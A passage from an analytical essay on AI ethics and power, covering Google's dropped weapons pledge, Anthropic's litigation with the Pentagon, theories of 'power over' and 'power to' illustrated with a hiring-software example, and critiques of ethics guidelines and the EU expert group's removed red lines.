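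Wilfley and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that they have found significant ethics washing. Washing requires conduct that falls short of what a company signals, and they counted only signals. A company that rarely uses the word "ethics" is, if anything, signalling less. Counting words can also overlook discussions of ethics, since an article about keeping children safe is about ethics whether or not it uses the term. The study better supports a narrower claim about whose expertise counts. When a company discusses its responsibilities as "safety" and "risk", it favours consulting engineers and compliance staff, and has less reason to ask social scientists or the communities its products affect. Even that is an inference from vocabulary, and someone would have to check it against whom OpenAI hired and consulted.

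### Google's pledge on weapons

Surveys and scores mostly cover companies under ordinary conditions. A commitment is tested harder when keeping it means giving up something the company wants, and two companies have faced that test over military work.

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June, Google announced that it would not renew its contract. It then published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google kept the right to work for armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and recruitment.

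This part of the principles was more specific than the promise to weigh benefits against risks. An engineer could read it and know that Google would not build a guidance system for a missile. It also had some force, because Google needed people who were hard to replace and had just shown they would object. Munn's terms "meaningless" and "toothless" therefore described this part poorly in 2018.

The pledge lasted until 4 February 2025, when Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they no longer rule out weapons. Google could make this change alone because its employees had won a statement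 of policy in 2018 but no right to vote on later versions. Their influence depended on being able to protest again, which had become riskier by April 2024, when Google dismissed dozens of workers after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

It's hard to say how much Google's pledge achieved while it was in force. The company's departure from Maven is poor evidence, because Google made that decision before it published the pledge. For more than six years, though, anyone inside Google who wanted a weapons contract would have had to break a public promise or get it withdrawn. That may have stopped some proposals before they reached a meeting, but outsiders have no way to count them.

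### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its limits on their use into contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court opinion that recounts the resulting dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass spying on Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

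On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because officials had used two separate legal powers against it. On 27 August 2026, a federal district court in California ruled for the company. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one in the other case. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

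Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress had required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American firms now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse (2026) discussed it on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse expected a rehearing because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major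 cases since 2018.

### What made the commitments hold

Anthropic's refusal is the clearest counterexample to the claim that companies drop their principles once keeping them hurts their business. It knew by 26 February that the Pentagon was serious, and it kept the two limits. This doesn't prove that its motives were purely ethical, since a company may also calculate that giving way would drive away employees or other customers. But an insincere company would normally have had less to lose by signing. Anthropic had earlier loosened its terms to allow some military uses, so its record shows which commitments it valued most, not that its principles always bind it.

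The form of the commitment also mattered. Google's pledge was on a web page that Google could edit, whereas Anthropic's limits were terms of an agreement that the Pentagon couldn't change without the company's consent. This gave the limits a force that few guidelines have, but only for as long as the customer wanted to keep buying. A customer barred by contract from using one company's product for mass surveillance can still go to a competitor with fewer scruples.

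Law played no visible part in Google's decision to make its pledge or to drop it. In Anthropic's case, the government used procurement law against a company that was keeping its commitment. The legal question was how far the state may go in excluding a supplier whose terms it rejects, and two courts gave different answers under different statutes. People who hope that law will enforce ethical principles usually have another kind of case in mind, in which a court makes a reluctant company comply. A law against mass surveillance would work differently from procurement law, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

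There is also an argument for the Pentagon's position that doesn't depend on this litigation. Voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company, so it seems odd for the managers to decide which lawful military uses are acceptable. One answer is that declining to sell something isn't governing, just as a printer who turns down a job doesn't control what people may read. This answer gets weaker as suppliers get fewer, and only a handful of companies make the most capable models. If they all imposed the same limit, they would in effect be setting policy. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's limits can still be uneasy that they depended on its executives, as Google's depended on executives who later changed their minds.

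The first dispute involved Google's employees, its managers and the Pentagon. The second mainly involved a chief executive, a cabinet member, their lawyers and the judges. The people in the drone footage had no part in either dispute, and neither did the people a mass surveillance system would have watched, except that only the Americans among them could vote. Anthropic's limit, as the court described it, covered the mass surveillance of Americans, so it did not protect anyone else even while it held.

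## Power over and power to

The people in the drone footage were in a weak position, partly because others could decide what happened to them and partly because they could do almost nothing to influence those decisions. Political theorists call the first problem other people's "power over" them and the second their lack of "power to". They have argued since the 1950s about what each term means and whether both describe the same thing.

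A smaller case makes the definitions easier to compare. Suppose a town has 20 large employers, and 18 of them buy the same hiring system from the same supplier. The software scores every application out of 100 and takes off points for gaps in a person's work history. The employers interview only applicants who score above 70. A forklift driver who spent three years caring for her father scores 62, so a warehouse manager who uses the system doesn't interview her. She and some other rejected applicants have formed an association.

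### Changing what people do

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl compared two people who give orders to drivers. A man on a street corner "commands" everyone to keep to the right, and everyone does. Nobody would call this power, because the drivers would have kept to the right anyway. But a policeman at a junction has power if he orders drivers who would normally go straight on to turn, and they turn. Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do".

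Dahl turned this into a measure. Let *w* be something A might do, and *x* something B might do in response. A's power over B is the difference that *w* makes to the probability of *x*:

M = P(*x* given *w*) − P(*x* given not *w*)

Dahl's example is a student who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if Dahl threatens to fail him. Dahl's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If the threat made no difference, his power would be zero. Power can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the son goes swimming because of the request.

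A full description of A's power also includes its "base" (the resources A can use), the means A uses, and its "scope" (the range of responses A can get). Suppose the warehouse manager requires every applicant to record a 40-minute test. If 2% of applicants would take it voluntarily and 95% take it when the alternative is rejection, the manager's power over them is 0.93 within that scope. The jobs are the base of that power, and the threat of rejection is the means.

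These figures can't show who has the most power in the town. Dahl could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl saw only arbitrary ways to combine the number of people, the kind of response and the change in probability on a single scale. The same problem arises in comparing a manager who decides the outcome for 200 applicants with a supplier who slightly changes the chances of 20,000.

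The order of events also matters. Dahl imagines a company president whose officials immediately obey every new policy, but the head of sales has always suggested the policy first. The warehouse manager may be in a similar position if he interviews whoever the software ranks highest. An investigator who watched only the manager would credit him with power that belongs largely to the software's supplier, who chose what to score.

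### Agendas and desires

Dahl's formula is easiest to apply when one person makes a demand and another gives way. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also use power to keep questions from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, added in 1974 that power can shape what people want, so that they never object. Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power: winning decisions, setting the agenda and shaping desires. According to a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Lukes thought all three views shared the idea that A affects B "in a manner contrary to B's interests".

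Suppose the applicants' association asks the employers' federation to stop deducting points for time spent caring for relatives, and the employers win the decision by voting the request down. In most years there is no vote, because the employers control the agenda and the federation's meetings cover only which version of the software to buy. A researcher who counted votes would find no conflict in those years. The forklift driver may also come to believe that she is worth no more than 62 points, and stop applying for jobs she could do. If the supplier's publicity encouraged that belief, Lukes would count this as power over her, even if she said she had no complaint.

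The third dimension is the most disputed, because anyone who alleges it claims to know the driver's interests better than she does. She might be right that the job wouldn't suit her. Haugaard (2020), in *The four dimensions of power*, keeps the third dimension but replaces "false consciousness", the Marxist term for people's mistaken beliefs about their own position, with "consciousness-raising". This suggests a fairer test, which is to tell the driver how the score treats carers and see whether she still accepts it. If she then objects, her earlier contentment probably depended on not knowing.

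### Power that nobody decided on

Structural power comes from institutions, laws, markets and norms rather than from any single actor's decision. Suppose the driver has a 10% chance of an interview at each of the 18 employers. If each employer read applications in its own way and these chances were independent, she would have an 85% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all 18 use the same score and cutoff, they all give her the same answer, and that chance falls to 10%. The real drop would be smaller, because employers who read applications themselves often share the same prejudices. But no employer chose to reduce her overall chance. Each bought the software to save time, and her chance at each one is still 10%.

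The warehouse manager did little to bring this about, but he benefits from it because applicants with few other options will accept lower pay. Lukes and Haglund discuss in *Power and luck* whether people in this position have power or are merely lucky. For the manager, the answer seems to depend on what he could do. If he is free to ignore the cutoff, he has a power over the driver that he isn't using. If head office set the cutoff and checks that he follows it, he is closer to being lucky.

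Responsibility for structural power is also hard to assign. Haugaard finds a contradiction in Lukes, who includes institutional practices in his account of power and quotes with approval Marx's remark that people make history but not in circumstances of their choosing. Yet Lukes also insists that part of the point of locating power is "fixing responsibility". Haugaard explains that Lukes mixes a sociological claim about how power works with a moral claim about whom to blame. If we keep these claims apart, we can say that the shared cutoff in the town constrains the driver whether or not anybody is to blame for it, and that she can ask for a change without first finding a culprit.

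The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two strands in the work of Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian. In one, power is a relation in which "certain persons exercise power over others", much as it was for Dahl. In the other, power also shapes the people who are subject to it, including their habits and their sense of what they can do. Haugaard illustrates this second strand with Dahl's policeman. A driver with the temperament of a feudal knight would probably kill the policeman, Haugaard writes, and the policeman's orders work partly because drivers have learned the self-discipline to follow the highway code even when they would rather not.

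In the town, school leavers learn to avoid gaps in their work history and to describe themselves in phrases that the software rewards. After a few years, they may think of a career as a score to keep up. But some of what they learn, such as how to write a clear application, is useful elsewhere. On Foucault's view, the same process can both constrain people and give them abilities, so it would be a mistake to look for an original applicant whom the process hasn't shaped.

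### Power as an ability

Theorists of "power to" start with what the driver herself can do. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out in 1972 that the word "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which mean "to be able". In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she described power in this sense as "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal". Pitkin concluded that "power over" and "power to" are different concepts. Power over requires at least one other person, but people can have the power to do something entirely alone, as the driver can when she stacks pallets with no one else there.

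Peter Morriss, a political philosopher, developed this into a full theory. He defines power as an agent's capacity "to effect outcomes" (quoted in Abizadeh 2023, *The Grammar of Social Power*). He also distinguishes ability from what he calls "ableness", which depends on opportunity as well as skill. The driver has the ability to do warehouse work but not the ableness, because nearly every warehouse in town uses the score. A course in advanced forklift driving would increase her ability but might not change her ableness.

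Morriss warns against two mistakes. One, the "vehicle fallacy", is to mistake the resources that give people power for the power itself. Suppose a charity gives the driver a free AI program that rewrites applications to suit the hiring system. If every other applicant uses it too, all the scores rise, and employers with the same number of vacancies raise the cutoff. She then has a new resource but no better chance of an interview. Keith Dowding, another theorist of power, objects that counting resources is not a fallacy if one measures them relative to what other people have. This is a reasonable correction, since a program that only the driver had might well get her an interview. But measuring resources this way requires knowing how applicants compete, not just what they own.

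The "exercise fallacy" is the mistake of equating power with its use. The supplier could lower the score of every carer in town by changing one number. It has this power even in years when it leaves the number alone, so an audit of its past decisions would not reveal this power. The association may also have unused power. If its members could organise a boycott, the employers might make concessions to avoid one, and a researcher who counted boycotts would wrongly conclude that the association was weak.

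Critics often accuse Dahl of this fallacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his definition among those based on the actual exercise of power. The charge is only partly fair, because Dahl wrote that A "can get" B to act, and that comparisons of power should look at the responses people "are capable of evoking". But his measure is hard to apply to a power that nobody has ever used, because there are no responses to observe. In 1974 Lukes opposed defining power as "power to" because he thought it obscured conflict, but by 2005 he accepted that power is "a potentiality, not an actuality".

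### Acting together

The driver can't get the supplier to change the scoring by herself, however able she is. In 1970, the political theorist Hannah Arendt defined power as "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert". She thought power appears when people act together and disappears when they disperse. If 400 members of the association agreed not to apply to the warehouse in the weeks before Christmas, when it needs temporary staff, they would put pressure on the manager that none of them could alone.

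Taken literally, Arendt's account would leave the association with no power between campaigns, which conflicts with Morriss's view that people keep a power while they aren't using it. It seems better to say that the association stays powerful as long as its members could still come together quickly. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised the more serious objection that Arendt's definition excludes power in the sense of imposing one's will on others. Someone who used only Arendt's definition could describe the boycott but would need another word for what the employers do to the driver.

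Mary Parker Follett, an early American writer on management, had already contrasted "power over" with "power with". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her "power with" is a collective ability that depends on reciprocity among the members of a group. Numbers alone don't produce this ability. The town had 400 rejected applicants before the association existed, but most had never met, and each had reason to treat the others as competitors.

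The feminist philosopher Amy Allen brought the three notions together. In *Rethinking Power* (1998), she argued that feminists had tended to emphasise either men's domination of women or women's empowerment, and that both emphases were one-sided. A theory that covers only domination overlooks the power women have, and can overlook the power some women hold over others because of race or class. One that covers only empowerment does little to explain what holds women back.

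Allen, in *The Power of Feminist Theory* (1999), defines power over as the ability to constrain the choices available to others "in a nontrivial way". Eating the last brownie in the house constrains a housemate who wanted it, but this is usually too trivial to count. It would count if the housemate were severely malnourished. Power to is an individual's ability to attain an end, although other writers, including Morriss, don't restrict it to individuals. Power with is the ability of a group to act together for an agreed end.

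This account of power over fits the driver better than Dahl's. A rejection doesn't get her to do anything in particular, but it removes a choice she would have had. Allen's account also doesn't require intention. Allen argues that some men have power over women even though they intend not to, because the institutions around them work to men's advantage. A warehouse manager who feels sorry for carers can have power over the driver in the same way.

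None of the three is good or bad by definition. Allen gives the example of a basketball coach who has power over the players, deciding who plays and in which position, but uses it to help them improve. Soldiers who unjustly impose martial law have power with one another, and may depend on it to stay in control. The town's employers also have power with one another, since their federation meets regularly and can agree on a common cutoff, which makes it better at acting together than most associations of unemployed people.

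### One kind of power or two

Thomas Hobbes defined power in both ways. Abizadeh points out that in 1640 Hobbes described it as the excess of one person's power above another's, and in 1651 as a person's means to obtain some future good. Pitkin thought that power over and power to were separate concepts that nobody should try to merge. Allen and Lukes, in his later work, regard power over as one variety of power to. To constrain the driver, an employer must be able to do something, such as withhold an interview. But power to doesn't require power over, because the driver can stack pallets without constraining anybody.

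In *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, Pamela Pansardi (2011) argues that power to, like power over, refers to relations between people. She rejects the assumption behind Pitkin's distinction that power to belongs to one person. The driver's power to earn a living depends on employers, on the authority that issues her licence, and on other applicants. Pansardi concludes that power over and power to are distinguishable aspects of a single concept of social power. Haugaard describes her as treating power to as the primary concept and deriving power over from it, but that is closer to Allen's position.

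A defender of Pitkin can reply that dependence on others is a fact about how people live, not part of what "power" means. A castaway has the power to build a shelter without anyone else's involvement. This is correct, but it doesn't matter much in the town, where the driver needs other people's cooperation for nearly everything she wants from her working life. Pansardi's argument works well for this kind of social power, even if it doesn't cover every use of the word.

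Abizadeh blames much of the dispute on a different confusion. The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his will "despite resistance". Many later theorists therefore assumed that social power always means overcoming opposition, and equated it with power over. But people also get things done because others help them. Abizadeh defines an agent's power within a given social structure as a capacity to bring about certain outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, though there may be no helpers or no opponents. For example, the association might be able to get the deduction for carers removed with the help of a local newspaper and two sympathetic employers, despite the supplier's resistance. This definition covers both its power with the newspaper and any power it gains over the supplier.

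Mark Haugaard, a political sociologist, doubts that anyone needs to settle on one definition of power. Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, treats power as a "family resemblance" concept, a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used games as an example. Chess and a child bouncing a ball alone are both games, although only chess has a winner, and there may be no feature that all games share. Haugaard's family includes power over, power to, domination and several others. In the 2020 book, Haugaard compares these notions to a carpenter's tools. A chisel may be better or worse for a particular job, but no tool is best in general.

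Haugaard still wants writers to show that their definition is useful for the task at hand, and to signal when they switch to another. The hiring system's supplier might advertise that the system "empowers" employers, while the association complains about the supplier's "power". Both could be right, because the advertisement is about power to and the complaint is about power over, so it would be pointless to argue about which of them had understood power correctly.

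Haugaard's approach is enough for most purposes, and it does not undermine Allen's point. People must be able to do something in order to constrain others, whether power over is a kind of power to or a related concept. This has practical consequences for anyone who wants to increase people's power to act.

### How power to becomes power over

Hiring software that sorts 500 applications in a minute gives the warehouse manager a new power to compare people. It also gives him more power over them, because he can add conditions, such as the 40-minute test, without reading the results himself. The supplier could truthfully call the product empowering even though it leaves the driver worse off.

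Gains by weaker parties can work in the same way. Suppose the association wins a veto over changes to the scoring. Its members can now get unfair deductions removed, and they also have power over the employers and the supplier, which was the purpose of the campaign. Haugaard describes social movements' power over others as a consequence of their power to. Allen gives a similar example, the American campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. The campaigners acted together, and each needed some individual ability to do so. If they had succeeded, they would have constrained everyone who wanted to discriminate against women.

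Few people would object to constraining employers who discriminate. But the association could also use its veto to get extra points for people who have been out of work longest, most of whom are its members. If the number of interviews stayed the same, school leavers with no work history would lose some of theirs. They were never rejected under the old scoring, so they had no reason to join the association, and they have no vote on what it does.

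One person can gain power without anyone else losing it. Suppose the software misread the dates on the driver's application, and the association persuades employers to let applicants correct such errors. If the warehouse has had vacancies it couldn't fill, the driver gets a job, the manager gets an experienced worker, and no other applicant loses a place. Haugaard calls this "positive-sum" power, and thinks theorists who treat every gain in power as another person's loss make a profound mistake.

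Even this good result puts the driver under the manager's power, because he can now set her shifts and dismiss her. She accepts that because the wage lets her do things she couldn't do before. Haugaard argues that most domination depends on this kind of empowerment, since people put up with being controlled when they need what the relationship gives them. A count of people who gained jobs would record the driver's new "power to", but wouldn't show how much control she accepted in return.

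Resseguier's two tasks for ethics, limiting power over people and promoting their power to act, are therefore harder to separate in practice than in theory. Helping the association win its veto promotes the applicants' power to act, but the school leavers may then need protection from the association.

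## Why guidelines leave power relations in place

The supplier of the town's hiring software could keep to a typical AI ethics guideline and still decide alone what to score. Critics who complain about power think most guidelines work out this way. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many of the harms that AI does to historically excluded groups come from who controls data, who decides where to use AI systems, and who employs whom.
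2. Guidelines cover the properties of AI systems and the conduct of the people who develop them.
3. A system can have the right properties, and its developers can behave well, without any change in who controls it.
4. The organisations whose power is at issue help to write the guidelines.

Historically excluded groups are those long denied a share in decisions, for example because of race, sex, disability, class or colonial rule. Even without the claim about drafting, the argument shows that a firm could follow a guideline exactly and leave these harms in place. But that claim helps to explain why stronger guidelines don't replace the weak ones.

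### Where the harms come from

Control of data can shut people out of work and housing. *The State of AI Ethics October 2020*, from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarises a paper by Teresa Hodge and Laurin Leonard on criminal records. About one in three people in the United States have one. Nearly half of the FBI's background checks don't show how a case ended after an arrest, so an employer may turn away someone whose charges were dismissed. People with records also have no way to dispute much of what others buy and spread about them online.

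Decisions about where to use a system matter too. In the 1960s the Kansas City police began using a computer to help decide where to send officers. It drew on the race of people arrested and the number of crimes in each area. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) describes the increase in surveillance as particularly devastating for the city's Black residents. In a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac criticise the working conditions of people who label data for AI systems. They add that some developers deliberately test their products in countries with weak data protection laws.

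Other harms come from faults in the systems themselves. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, cites Joy Buolamwini's finding that commercial face recognition products made more errors on women and darker-skinned people, because their developers had trained them mainly on the faces of young white men. Better training data can correct that. The FBI's records are a mixed case, since completing them would help people whose charges did not lead to a conviction, but not people who were convicted. Nobody seems to have counted how many harms are of each kind, but the premise is only that many do not come from faults in the systems, which is hard to deny.

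### What guidelines cover

The surveys of guidelines found mostly transparency, fairness, privacy and similar values. The European Union's 2019 guidelines cover the same ground, though *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, describes them as more concrete than most. They require AI systems to respect human autonomy, prevent harm, and work fairly and intelligibly. People should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a decisive effect on their lives. Developers should assess the effect on fundamental rights before building a system, and their teams should be as diverse as possible. Some documents go further, but *AI4People*, an early comparison of AI principles, found only one that called for defending social insurance and other systems of mutual assistance.

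Some philosophers reply that the common principles already concern power, under other names. Transparency, privacy and autonomy are all kinds of "power to": the ability to find out what happens to your data and why a decision went against you, to control who knows what about you, and to run your own life. Justice, responsibility and trustworthiness protect people who are subject to someone else's power. On this reading, the principles share the aim of freeing people from control and increasing what they can do.

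This is a good account of what the principles are for, and critics can use it, since a strict reading of privacy or freedom could rule out a network of cameras. But a principle can protect people from power without changing who has it. When the forklift driver learns why she scored 62, she gains an ability she may be able to use, but the supplier can still double the deduction for carers the next day. *Position* (2025), which argues for a collective "right to AI", makes a similar distinction. The rights to an explanation and to contest a decision mostly entitle individuals to clarify or correct a system's outputs, but don't give them a share in setting its objectives. So the premise needs amending. Guidelines do deal with power, but mainly by encouraging the people who have it to use it well.

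Researchers in AI ethics are freer than companies to ask who should have that power. To see whether they do, Birhane and colleagues analysed 526 papers, nearly all those published from 2018 to 2021 by the field's two leading conferences, FAccT and AIES. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion. Two people independently rated 91% of the papers and agreed closely. A paper counted as "concrete" if it dealt with existing technology or particular people, and as "abstract" if it relied on hypothetical cases, universal principles or mathematical definitions. The raters also judged how seriously each paper took the unequal effects of AI on different groups, and whether it named the groups.

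Fifty-two per cent of the papers were concrete. Forty per cent didn't mention any effect of AI on individuals or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects without engaging with them. Of the latter, 62% didn't specify which groups they meant. But the field was improving. The share of papers that mentioned no effects fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share that dealt substantially with unequal effects rose from 12% to 37%.

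Birhane and colleagues also looked at how researchers used the data on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Many papers tried to make such predictions fairer. Most of these didn't ask what "reoffending" means in a country whose police and courts treat some groups as more likely to be criminals, or whether a better program would help those groups. This work neglected questions such as how to help convicted people return to society.

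Some of the ratings are open to argument. The raters gave their lowest rating, "inadequate", to a project with the Los Angeles city attorney's office that predicted who was likely to be rearrested so that the city could prepare social services for them. They objected that the project hardly considered how this would affect the people it made predictions about, given the record of American criminal justice. Another reader might think the project a clear improvement on using the same prediction to keep people in jail. And a paper about the mathematics of explanation may have no reason to name a group. The COMPAS papers are stronger evidence, because the researchers were working on a real institution and mostly took its purposes as given.

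### Equal accuracy and unequal policing

Suppose a city's police buy a face recognition system whose supplier has corrected the errors that Buolamwini found. In every ethnic group, it wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 people who aren't on the police watchlist and recognises 95% of those who are. Two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 500 residents wanted over unpaid fines. The police put all their cameras in Southside, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority.

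If the cameras scan 20,000 people a day who aren't on the watchlist, officers will mistakenly stop about 20 people a day in Southside and none in Northside. Once every wanted resident of Southside has passed a camera, the police will have found about 475 of them, and none in Northside. A police chief who looks only at the arrests may conclude that the offenders live in Southside and order more cameras there.

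The supplier's work on accuracy had some value. If the old system wrongly matched 5 in 1,000 Southside residents, the correction cuts mistaken stops from 100 a day to 20. But the police decide how many faces to scan. If they trust the new system enough to scan five times as many, mistaken stops will return to 100 a day, even though the system is equally accurate for everyone.

A defender of guidelines could say that fairness covers how people use a system as well as its error rates, and that a decent guideline would forbid singling out one district. The police would answer that they put the cameras where they record the most crime, and somebody would have to decide whether that reason is good enough. Some Southside residents might want the cameras, because they are also the most likely victims of crime there. But whether or not the cameras are justified, residents had no control over them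 before the supplier made the system fair and still have none.

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher on the EU's expert group, made a related point. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. If an untrustworthy company or government gets good, robust AI, it can behave unethically more effectively.

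In 2020 *Nature* published an article by the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri called "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". As quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kalluri argued that when AI researchers think their field is neutral, they overlook biased data and build systems that "advance the interests of the powerful". Kalluri wanted them to expose systems that concentrate power and to create new ones with the communities affected. The city's cameras shift power to the police, because they make it easier to find people in Southside and give the residents nothing comparable. If the police had to publish the time, place and outcome of every stop, some power would shift to the residents.

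Asking how AI shifts power is a good place to start, but it can't replace asking whether AI is fair. Birhane and colleagues take Kalluri to mean that genuine ethical work shifts power from the most powerful to the least. In the town with the hiring software, that principle would favour giving the applicants' association its veto, even if the school leavers then lost out. To object to that, one needs some idea of a fair share, as well as a record of who gained and lost power.

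### Explanations that help the wrong people

Southside is an invented case. *Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) describes four real ones from research on "explainable AI", which develops techniques for showing why a system made a particular prediction. This research is meant to put the principle of transparency into practice. Two of the three researchers work on explanations for medical images, and they found that the field was drifting away from the people it was supposed to serve.

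Explanations should let outsiders check a system, but in their first case, Jin and colleagues cite a study of real deployments in which most explanations went to engineers debugging their own models. In another study, of projects meant for social good in the Global South, many participants said they used explanation techniques mainly to help get their papers published.

The most common kind of explanation colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the prediction. This works well enough for a photograph of a bee, where anyone can see that the coloured patch is a leg. When the researchers showed neurosurgeons coloured brain scans, the surgeons could see which areas had mattered but not what about them indicated the tumour's grade. One surgeon called the maps "totally useless" without text.

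The third case concerns how researchers evaluate explanations. In a review of the field, 62 of 181 papers used plausibility, meaning how well an explanation matched what people already believed. Jin and colleagues did the same in their first project. Then a surgeon told them he was satisfied with an explanation and could trust the prediction, and they noticed that the prediction was wrong. A developer who rewards plausibility will get more explanations that persuade people whether or not the system is right.

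Finally, researchers often assume that explanation comes at the expense of performance. Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours from scans. The software alone was right 88% of the time. The surgeons became about as accurate when they saw its predictions, and adding explanations brought no further gain. They had improved by moving towards the software's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the explanations didn't help them tell the difference. However, Jin and colleagues later proved that if explanations reliably warned users of likely errors, a person and a system together could do better than either alone. Researchers who assume a trade-off have little reason to look for such explanations.

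In all four cases the technical side benefits, through easier publications or more trust in its products, while users are harmed by the mistakes. Jin and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance of power rather than to bad individuals. They argue that power works through "paths of least resistance", meaning that researchers who follow the field's conventions find it easier to get publications, funding and promotion.

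They show the pattern more convincingly than its cause. Photographs of bees are easy to find and neurosurgeons' time is expensive, so convenience alone could have produced much of the same research. They might reply that structural power often works through convenience, since somebody decides what funders and conferences will reward. That is fair, but it stretches "power" to cover almost any incentive and doesn't identify which one to change. The plausibility case matters most for the argument about guidelines, and it doesn't depend on their explanation of the cause. A hospital could meet a transparency principle by buying software that explains every prediction, and its doctors could end up less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

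### How Europe's red lines disappeared

The European Commission's expert group had 52 members when it wrote the 2019 guidelines. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed several of them, counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and 26 from industry once they included lobbying associations. Ten members came from consumer protection and civil rights organisations. Only four were experts in ethics, and the group had no academic expert on data protection. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: through its own expert, through the lobbying association Digitaleurope, and through the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

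The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", or things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. According to Metzinger, the industry members then pushed to have the term "red lines" removed from the entire document. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. It refers instead to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh up and document. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger objected that some situations have no ethically acceptable trade-off.

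The new wording changed who decides. A government that wants to score citizens would have to break a guideline that rules it out, but if the guideline asks for a careful weighing of tensions, the government can do the weighing itself and go ahead. The industry members only had to keep a ban out of the guidelines, not win an argument about citizen scoring. This is the kind of agenda-setting that Bachrach and Baratz described.

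This account comes mostly from Metzinger and Pachl, who were on the losing side. Pachl held Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, chiefly responsible for removing the term, and Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The dispute also didn't divide neatly between companies and academics. Bergmann, who helped to draft the red lines, worked for a company, and two academics, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, got a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that develop consciousness, deleted by threatening to withdraw. Such a group does need to consult companies, because they know what their systems can do and which rules they could follow, but it can do so without giving them half the seats.

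Perhaps guidelines should leave questions of power to the law. Software developers should not decide where the police put cameras, and using a guideline to settle the matter would give them an authority that belongs to elected governments. The EU's later AI Act, passed in 2024, lends this view some support. It bans certain kinds of social scoring and restricts the police's use of live face recognition, though it doesn't apply to military systems. Metzinger himself wanted rules that were binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate.

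The division of labour fails when work on guidelines delays work on law. The expert group's other task was to recommend how the EU should regulate AI. Klöver and Fanta report that it stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late, and that it had not resumed when the guidelines came out the following April. This looks more like bad scheduling than a deliberate delay, but it still gave the companies more time.

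### The veil of ignorance

Lobbying can't explain everything that AI ethics leaves out, since nobody lobbied most of the academics whose papers Birhane and colleagues read. Resseguier blames the habits of mainstream ethics. The subtitle of the 2023 chapter, "lifting the veil of ignorance in AI ethics", borrows a phrase from John Rawls's theory of justice.

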